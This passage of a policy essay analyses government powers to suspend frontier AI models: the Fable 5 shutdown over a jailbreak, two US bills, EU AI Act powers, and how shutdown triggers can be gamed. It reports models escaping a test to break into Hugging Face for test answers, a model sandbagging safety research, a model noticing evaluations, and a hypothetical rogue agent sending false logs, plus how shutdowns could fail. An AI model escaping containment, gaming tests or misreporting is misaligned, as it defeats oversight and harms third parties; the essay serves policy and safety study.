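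Without a standard, personal relations can matter a lot, and a company with the same flaw but a better relationship with officials might never have received the letter. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one source said that if Anthropic couldn't make its models immune to jailbreaks, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) later credited Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, with helping to repair the relationship through repeated conversations with Lutnick and another official.

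Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law. The company has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### Costs and proportionality

Most of the people who lost access had done nothing wrong. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Security teams lost Mythos 5 while they were using Anthropic's models to find weaknesses before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that the restriction cut into the short time defenders had to prepare. More than a hundred security and technology executives signed a letter asking the government to reverse the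 order.

The shutdown also hurt the United States diplomatically. French politicians cited it as proof that a country that depends on foreign AI can be cut off. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that abruptly ending all foreign use of the best American models undercut the administration's own AI export program.

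The best argument for the order is that officials faced a possible danger that could spread quickly. Anthropic had repeatedly warned about what the underlying model could do, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. The NSA had reportedly confirmed that the safeguards could fail, and the company wouldn't pause voluntarily. The model was also only three days old, so few customers were likely to depend on it yet, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Even some critics of the order think Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down itself. The blogger thezvi argues this in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, despite believing that there was no real jailbreak.

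Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Officials could answer that they were concerned only with models as capable as Mythos. But a jailbreak of such a model is especially dangerous only if it unlocks abilities other models lack, and Anthropic's tests indicated that this one didn't.

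Export control was also a crude tool. The policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that the order shut out allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defense. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. Companies have a reason to keep reports of weaknesses to themselves if such a report can lead to a product's withdrawal worldwide.

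A short pause is much easier to defend than an 18-day shutdown. Suppose officials believed on June 12 that there was a 20% chance the jailbreak exposed the model's full hacking abilities, and that if it did, a one-day pause would prevent nine times as much harm as the pause would cause users if the model were safe. The withdrawal inequality puts the threshold at 10%, so the pause would be justified. If tests then showed that weaker models could do the same things, and the probability fell to 2%, the pause should end.

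Anthropic had made that claim about other models on the first evening, and government experts could have checked it against Amazon's report fairly quickly. After the G7 summit in mid-June, President Trump was asked whether Anthropic was a national security threat and replied, "Well, not now. But a week ago, maybe," according to The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. Fable 5 remained offline until July 1. Officials may have had evidence they couldn't share, but nothing they made public explains why the suspension had to last that long.

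## Emergency powers in law and in current bills

The Commerce Department used an export law in June because no US statute set out when the government may suspend a dangerous model. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued days later that the government has enormous power over frontier AI (the most capable models) but no coherent legal framework for using it.

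On July 23, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would each grant an emergency power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before it causes harm. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after certain incidents.

Both bills have bipartisan sponsors but have progressed slowly. In early September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the committees that received it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress lacked consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

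### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records could apply that limit. Commerce officials could later raise it but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations than the limit, Section 8 will not cover them.

To suspend or restrict a model, the Secretary must find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model:

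- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The numbers set how large the harm must be, but not how likely. One Secretary could treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of 51 deaths as material, while another might wait until the chance was one in ten. The bill also defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending", and applies it to the risk rather than to the disaster. On a literal reading, a model that might enable an attack next year presents an imminent risk today. A court might require more urgency, because that reading makes "imminent" almost redundant.

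The definition closely follows one in SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A broad definition does little harm in that law because it only leads to more disclosure, but under Section 8 nearly the same definition could justify switching off a service that millions of people use.

The Secretary also doesn't have to consider what a withdrawal would cost. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage over the next three months, and losing access to it for that long would cost its users $2 billion. Withdrawal would prevent an expected loss of only $50 million, so the withdrawal inequality counts heavily against withdrawing the model, but the Secretary could still make the finding. The bill does consider benefits elsewhere, by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed outside reviewers to assess whether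 a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The Secretary can reduce the cost of an order by narrowing it. The order may restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, and may apply only while specified safeguards are absent. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company to offer a model unless a certain classifier screens every answer. Deciding that the classifier is necessary takes judgment, but software can check whether it is running, for instance by attestation. However, the bill doesn't require such conditions to be checkable, so a Secretary could again choose one that is hard to check, such as users' nationality.

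### From a provisional order to a final one

Under the bill, an outside reviewer who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This duty would cover only reviewers of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary could act on other information, and against smaller developers, but would not have to act even after a referral. The bill therefore does more to prevent false alarms than to prevent missed dangers.

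Any suspension must begin with a provisional order. The Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk to issue one, without a prior technical assessment. The developer must first get a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the source of the danger, what the developer has to stop, any correction that would remove the danger, and the criteria for lifting the order.

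The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Putting the burden of proof on the government helps the developer, but the bill doesn't define "adequate", and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. Courts can't review the provisional order at this stage, except on constitutional grounds.

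A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a full written finding that states its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. No assessment is required if the Secretary hasn't published any methods, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish them.

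The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A model could therefore be off for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the suspension again. Once the order is final, the developer can ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

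The Secretary must lift an order if the developer meets the criteria stated in it, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that applies to have an order lifted must get an answer within 14 days. The first condition could put a dangerous model back in use. For example, an order might require a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts at a jailbreak. If the developer achieves this and officials then decide that 99% was too low, the Secretary must still lift the order and can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A cautious Secretary might therefore prefer vague criteria, which would leave the developer unsure what would get the order lifted.

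Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This prevents a company from escaping the order by retraining the model and renaming it, but it also means that a company that repairs a model by fine-tuning it still has to wait for the Secretary's permission.

Each violation carries a fine of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find paying one fine a day cheaper than complying. The bill's criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for people who willfully violate an order would probably be a stronger deterrent.

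### How the bill would have applied to Fable 5

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been law in June 2026, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had served a provisional order on Anthropic on June 12. The table assumes that Anthropic immediately requested a hearing and applied to have the order lifted.

| Deadline in the bill | Latest date | What had actually happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| **Commerce sends Congress the order and its basis (3 days)** | June 15 | Anthropic's staff were meeting Commerce officials |
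| **Commerce answers the request to lift the order (14 days)** | June 26 | Listed US organizations could use Mythos 5 again |
| **Commerce decides the hearing (30 days)** | July 12 | Fable 5 had been back since July 1 |
| **The provisional order lapses (7 days after the decision)** | July 19 | Fable 5 had been back since July 1 |

The bill would have allowed the shutdown on June 12, and its deadlines might not have ended it sooner. The main difference is that Lutnick would have had to explain the shutdown in a provisional order that described the danger "with reasonable particularity" and stated what would end the suspension. At the hearing, Anthropic would have seen the evidence and could have tested the officials' claims about the jailbreak.

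Customers would have had less recourse under the bill. No court could have considered Legion LegalTech's June lawsuit before a final order unless the company raised a constitutional claim.

Whether the facts would have met the definition depends on which account of the jailbreak was right. If attackers could remove all the safeguards, a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage would have been a plausible risk. If the jailbreak exposed only what Anthropic described, the Secretary would have struggled to connect it to damage on that scale.

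Anthropic's main technical argument was that other public models could do the same things. That argument wouldn't settle the matter under Section 8. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model such as Claude or GPT). Under this exclusion, Anthropic could cite a published security bulletin describing the flaw in its favor, but not the same description from Kimi K2.7.

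The restriction makes sense because, without it, two companies with equally dangerous models could each point to the other, and the Secretary could stop neither. But Anthropic could still have relied on another part of the definition, which counts help with a cyber weapon only if it "is not publicly available" and makes no exception for help from AI models. Anthropic could have argued that anything a public model offers is publicly available, and also that Fable 5 would not "materially contribute" to an attack that other models could support equally well. A court would have to decide how to reconcile the clauses.

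The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued on that ground. But this might not have stopped Lutnick from using export controls, because he cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. The government could have called that a different ground, and the dispute would then have been about the officials' real reasons.

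The exclusivity rule doesn't apply to states. The bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't mention state orders to withdraw a product, so California's DMV could probably still bar a robotaxi from freeways.

### Orders after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would first have the Department of Homeland Security require large providers to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, remove all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. When writing its rules, the department would also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving essential operations to an earlier version. The bill's term "deployment-corrections framework" recalls the graded restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

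The initial rules would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing. The department would have to update both definitions every year, so, unlike Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, it could adjust them if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

The department could order a company to use its controls only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if a system does any of the following outside testing:

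- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend
- conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the second condition sets a harm threshold, and it is much lower than the one in the FRONTIER Act. The last two could cover a lot of behavior that harms nobody. OpenAI discovered that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing worse work on safety research, and that behavior might count as concealment.

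The last condition could apply even to fairly ordinary mistakes. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and pursued an unintended goal in one task per million, the company would have ten covered incidents a day. The bill would require it to report each one within 15 days, and the department would almost always have legal grounds for an order. Its orders would have to be "proportionate" to the incident, so in practice it would use judgment to decide which of the thousands of incidents a year deserved a response.

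An order would have no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for restoring the system. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours. The department would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make it wait for a final order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

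The bill allows an order only after an incident has happened, but some of its supporters expect it to cover more. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe.

The sponsors also cite the shutdown of Fable 5, when Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". Commerce couldn't have used their bill instead, because officials never publicly identified an incident of any of the four kinds.

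### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The other event behind the bill was a security breach that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model caused the breach while the company was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were looking for the answers to the test, Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported.

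More details emerged over the following weeks. The models had roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. They had also targeted a customer of another AI company.

The bill that followed might not have allowed the government to issue an order in response, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test of their hacking abilities, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was exempt.

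The government could reply that nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack on Hugging Face, so it took place outside the test even though it began there. A weaker reply is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's systems weren't part of one. That reply is weaker because the bill treats red-teaming as one kind of structured testing, so "other structured testing" could include tests without a controlled environment. The drafters could remove the doubt by limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test environment.

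Lawmakers have good reason to keep some exemption for test results. To study how models resist shutdown or hide their abilities, companies provoke them into doing so. If every such result were grounds for an order, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests.

The FRONTIER Act handles this case somewhat better. It lists the loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" for developers to report, whether or not anyone was harmed, and makes no exception for tests. An emergency order could also cover a model that a company uses only internally, which matters because one of the two models was unreleased. But to issue an order, the Secretary would still have to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stealing test answers did far less harm than that, so the finding would have to rest on what the models might do if they escaped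 again. Because of the incident, Subramanyam wants to add language on containing models, according to Kelley.

### Powers already in force in the European Union

The EU AI Act gives authorities similar powers without setting a threshold for deaths or damage. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026.

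National authorities supervise most AI systems built on such models. If an authority finds that a system breaks the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company gets at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority can restrict the system's availability on the national market or remove it. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand action over a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is dangerous.

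The last of these powers is useful for dangers that the drafters didn't foresee, because even a system that complies with every rule can be withdrawn. The weakness of the EU approach is that it is slow. Article 93 sets no deadlines, and 15 working days is three weeks, longer than Fable 5 was offline. An authority can set a shorter period, but it has to evaluate the system first.

| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
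|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| **What allows an order** | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| **Fixed level of harm** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million, for one of four kinds of incident | None |
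| **How long it lasts** | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit | No limit |
| **What ends it** | Stated criteria, or the end of the imminent risk | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Status** | Bill introduced July 23, 2026 | Bill introduced July 23, 2026 | In force |

### Objections to a government switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The bills specify who would give the order, but they differ on who that is. They could also conflict if Congress passed both as written, because an order from Homeland Security based on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule unless Congress added a reference to Section 8 to the other bill.

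The scope of an order is also fairly clear, since each order would have to specify what it shuts off. Klaassen and Frazier are most convincing about when a shutdown is justified, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't specify the necessary probability and the AI Kill Switch Act allows an order after almost any unintended behavior. A power meant for unforeseen emergencies has to be somewhat vague. But Congress could at least require the Secretary to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and the cost of the order, so that a court could see how the Secretary had weighed them.

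A commentary in CyberScoop argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, far too much discretion to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk. The bill's broad definition of "loss-of-control" supports this objection. The commentary also objects to using revenue and computing power to measure risk. These measures are crude, since a small company can have a dangerous model, but anyone can check them, and they spare small companies the cost of compliance.

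Another objection in the commentary is that the bill would deliberately weaken systems that need to be extremely secure. This is less convincing for hosted models, because their providers can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would leave the controls with the company rather than give the government its own switch. The company would still have to protect those controls from intruders who wanted to cause an outage.

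The commentary also warns that foreign governments won't want American AI that Washington can turn off. French politicians drew that conclusion from the Fable 5 shutdown, which happened before either bill existed. A law with published criteria and time limits might worry foreign customers less than the current uncertainty does, but only if the government stopped using other laws for the same purpose.

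The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to science fiction scenarios, such as an AI that locks its operators out of their own servers. The Hugging Face breach weakens that criticism, since models had by then escaped a test and broken into another company, though they had not locked anyone out. A legal order to the developer would help less in more extreme scenarios.

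### Obstacles to carrying out an order

Ordering a shutdown is simplest when the developer runs the model and is willing to obey, as Anthropic was in June. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what US authorities could do if a system had escaped its operator's control and the developer couldn't or wouldn't stop it. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity quickly.

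Cutting the power is the last of six steps in their analysis. First, the developer or the company using the system has to notice the problem, and they may not if the system hides what it is doing. Either of them, or a cloud provider, can then disconnect it and cancel its passwords, but it may have accounts that nobody knows about. The developer can shut down the model itself, unless copies are running on machines it doesn't control. The data center's operator can turn off those machines, but may be unwilling or unreachable, and getting a court order takes time. Network companies could then cut the site off from the internet, but they would have to block every connection, and the legal authority to compel them is untested or ill-suited.

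If all of that fails, officials could try to have the utility disconnect the site. But data centers have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run it are more numerous, smaller and harder to notice than training sites.

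Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a rented data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new accounts for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the agent or the machines.

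Neither bill deals well with this case. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The firm might fall into the last group because it has a license from the developer, but the data center's owner has no obvious connection to the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, so the firm would probably be exempt. Unlike Section 8, that act provides for audits and on-site inspections to verify that a company has obeyed an order.

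The same gap affects open-weight models. A stranger who has downloaded the weights isn't acting in concert with the developer, so an order to the developer wouldn't bind that person.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision. They think that if private companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting power through the grid is a weak backup at best. Congress could speed up the court process by letting officials seek an emergency order directly against a data center's operator, but this would help only if the system stayed where it was. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move to other machines faster than officials can find it.

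## How each kind of trigger can be gamed or evaded

A trigger may fail because people who stand to gain interfere with it, even when someone has the authority and the means to withdraw the system. Developers can keep a dangerous system from meeting the condition, and outsiders can make a safe one meet it. Officials can act, or decline to act, for reasons unrelated to danger. Bright-line triggers are generally easier to game because everyone can see what to avoid, while judgment-based triggers are more vulnerable to delay and favoritism.

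### Goodhart's law

Most bright-line triggers measure a stand-in for danger, such as a complaint rate or a test score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes less informative once someone tries to control or improve it.

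*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table gives examples for AI.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Regressional** | Choosing the best score also selects for luck | A company tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest unsafe answers |
| **Extremal** | At extreme scores, the usual relationship no longer holds | A model gets almost no complaints because it is so agreeable that users miss its errors |
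| **Causal** | Someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for | A redesign hides the complaint button, and complaints fall |
| **Adversarial** | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A developer trains a model on the questions in a regulator's test |

In the simplest regressional case, the measure M is the true goal G plus random error:

M = G + error

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system and picks the one with the best safety score. If the versions differ in true safety about as much as the test's random errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average version will be luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this seems the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician can allow for the luck. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between the score and true safety can change sharply as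 a system is scaled up.

The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the effect is weak if the errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough compared with real differences in the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. A company that picks the top scorer from 20 versions may lose little, but one that uses software to search millions of versions for the best safety score could end up with the version that best exploits the test's mistakes.

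### Passing the test

A developer that can choose its own test has a good chance of finding one that its model passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the developer runs all five and publishes only the best result, it has a 41% chance of publishing a pass. Naming the test in advance would prevent this, but Anthropic stopped doing so in 2024 partly because its most accurate tests changed too often.

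Volkswagen cheated on a test that regulators had chosen. Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a federal certificate that it meets emissions standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

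The first of these cars went on sale in 2008, and the EPA accused the company in September 2015. An outside research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had been the first to notice that emissions on the road didn't match those in the laboratory (Electronic Design, *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*).

The test failed because the cars behaved differently on the road, not because the laboratory's instruments were faulty. Even genuine attestation wouldn't have exposed this, because each car ran the same approved software in the laboratory and on the road. Attestation would expose a cruder trick, such as giving the regulator a model with a safety filter that customers' servers lack.

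Some AI systems also behave differently when they suspect a test, whether or not their developers intended it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean that the model changed its behavior, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

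Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognize the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of models are dangerous and that safe models always pass. If dangerous models pass 5% of the time, a model that has passed has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If they recognize the test and pass half the time, the chance is about 5%. A bright-line trigger treats a pass the same way in both cases, while a reviewer can give it less weight in the second case but may have little idea how much less.

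The best available defense is to compare test results with behavior in ordinary use, as the research group did with Volkswagen's cars. After the scandal, the EPA decided to stop relying only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). For an AI service, this comparison requires reading some customers' conversations, which reduces their privacy. It also can't reveal a danger until users have faced it.

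### Staying just under the limit

A developer can also stay just under a limit and remain almost as dangerous as if it had crossed it. Many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 workers. These firms must create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative, and report details of all their employees to the Labor Ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a large bulge in the number of French firms just below 50 workers between 1995 and 2007, and a sharp drop from 49 to 50. US firms showed no such bulge.

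Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost a firm as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would, and this fairly modest cost was enough to keep many firms below the line. A company whose model crosses a withdrawal threshold could lose all its revenue from that model, so it has a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold.

The law allowed these firms to stay small, so they weren't necessarily cheating. A developer could likewise avoid Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act by training a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of just over 10²⁶. That would be legal, but using 1% less computing would hardly make the model safer.

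A limit can make careful companies less careful. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) cites a rule limiting how many hours airline crews may work. Airlines began scheduling crews as close to the maximum as possible, so some crews may now be more overworked than before the rule. Similarly, a company with a 1.5% complaint rate might dismiss some safety reviewers because the withdrawal trigger is set at 3%.

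Clustering of measurements just below a limit can help auditors detect gaming. Suppose the limit on a service's hourly complaint rate is 3%, and last year the rate was between 2.8% and 3% in 60 hours but between 3% and 3.2% in only four. Natural variation would be unlikely to produce such an abrupt drop in the number of hours at the limit. Staff may have fixed problems whenever the rate approached 3%, which is what the limit is for, or they may have reclassified complaints to stay below it. An auditor would have to read a sample of the complaints to find out. This method needs many observations, so it doesn't work for rare disasters.

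A company can also stay under a limit by changing what counts as the same system. Suppose a robotaxi company must take its cars off freeways after three of them enter closed lanes within 30 days. If it updates its software every week and restarts the count each time, the rule applies only when all three incidents happen in the same week. The count should continue through an update unless the company shows that the update fixed the cause. This makes the rule harder to apply mechanically, because someone has to assess the fix.

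A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, as Anthropic has done several times. Its August report lists changes to two thresholds, one for novel biological and chemical weapons and one for automating AI research.

Finally, a company can classify incidents as less serious than they are. Even a rule that stops a model after three "serious" incidents depends on who decides which incidents are serious. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company could conclude that its chatbot contributed too little to a death for the death to count as a serious incident. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of the incidents the company rated minor.

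### Accepting a known fault

A developer can evade a judgment-based trigger without passing a test, by asking for more data, waiting for the next version or deciding that the fault is tolerable. If its commitment depends on what competitors do, it can also interpret their behavior in whatever way lets it keep the system deployed.

People can drift into this without intending to deceive. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault its engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits Vaughan's 1996 book with popularizing the term "normalization of deviance", which describes how departures from safety rules become routine in an organization.

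Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas wasn't supposed to damage them, so the first erosion violated the design specifications. Engineers analyzed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls that first decision a turning point. From then on, NASA took further erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted, and each time worse erosion caused no harm, it accepted more.

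NASA also lowered the joint's official rating from "Criticality 1" to "1-R", the rating for parts with a backup. In the month before the Challenger launch, it closed the problem in its reporting system. A year earlier, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas had eroded one O-ring and reached its backup. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority, and they still had no test data when cold weather became a concern on the eve of the Challenger launch.

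Vaughan's *System Effects* argues that the warnings had so little effect because a flight with erosion was often followed by one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They dismissed the worst cases as unlikely to recur, and the milder ones became routine. Each safe return reinforced the belief that the fault was harmless. The shuttle had completed 24 flights in a row before the Challenger accident, but even a rocket with a 5% chance of failing on each launch has a 29% chance of doing that.

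Nobody had hidden the erosion from senior managers, but they relied on the project's own engineers to interpret it, so each review passed the same assessment upward. Penalties for false reports would have made little difference, because the engineers believed what they wrote.

A bright-line trigger might have stopped the shuttle launches, but only if NASA couldn't waive it. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings rather than stop flying to redesign the joint. A strict rule grounding the fleet for any O-ring erosion would have forced a redesign. But the shuttle had anomalies in many parts on every mission, so a rule covering all of them would have grounded it permanently. NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, over faults it recognized as clearly dangerous.

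A more practical defense would be to forbid lowering a fault's rating without new test results. At NASA, this rule would have made it more urgent to get the missing data on cold weather. But engineers would also have to spend time testing many faults that really are minor.

### Outsiders who set off a trigger

Someone who wants a service offline, such as a rival or an extortionist, can try to set off its trigger deliberately. There is little public record of anyone doing this to an AI service, so the risk has to be judged from how the triggers work. Sensitive bright-line triggers are the most exposed. In the sequential test described earlier, five violations within about 3,100 sessions raise an alarm, so one person with a reliable jailbreak could take the model offline for everyone. If the service stops after a single dangerous answer, that person needs to succeed only once.

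Complaint limits are harder to trip when a service is busy. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions an hour and complain about 1% of the answers. To reach a 3% limit, an attacker would have to ask about 2,100 more questions in an hour and complain about every answer. At night, when the service handles only 5,000 questions an hour, about 100 would be enough. The provider can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of complaints as well as a rate, but it will then react more slowly to a real fault at night.

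Counting at most one violation per account would also help, because an attacker would need many accounts. The provider could make those harder to get by checking identities, though honest users would lose some privacy. But a person who obtains dangerous help 50 times would count only once. The provider could block that account immediately and stop the whole service only when violations come from many unrelated accounts.

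Attackers can also use false alarms to prepare for later misuse. If an attacker trips a breaker every night for a week, staff may raise its limit or start ignoring it. Attestation checks are harder for outsiders to trip, because they would have to tamper with a server or its network connection.

A human reviewer may recognize a coordinated campaign that a breaker would count as real complaints. But people can also be misled, for example by a company that exaggerates a competitor's flaw in a call to officials. A commercial interest doesn't make a report false, and it can favor or oppose a shutdown. Amazon, whose warning led to the Fable 5 order, was a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. Officials should therefore test the reported flaw themselves and run the same test on competing models, though they may not have time in an emergency.

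### Officials who misuse or withhold discretion

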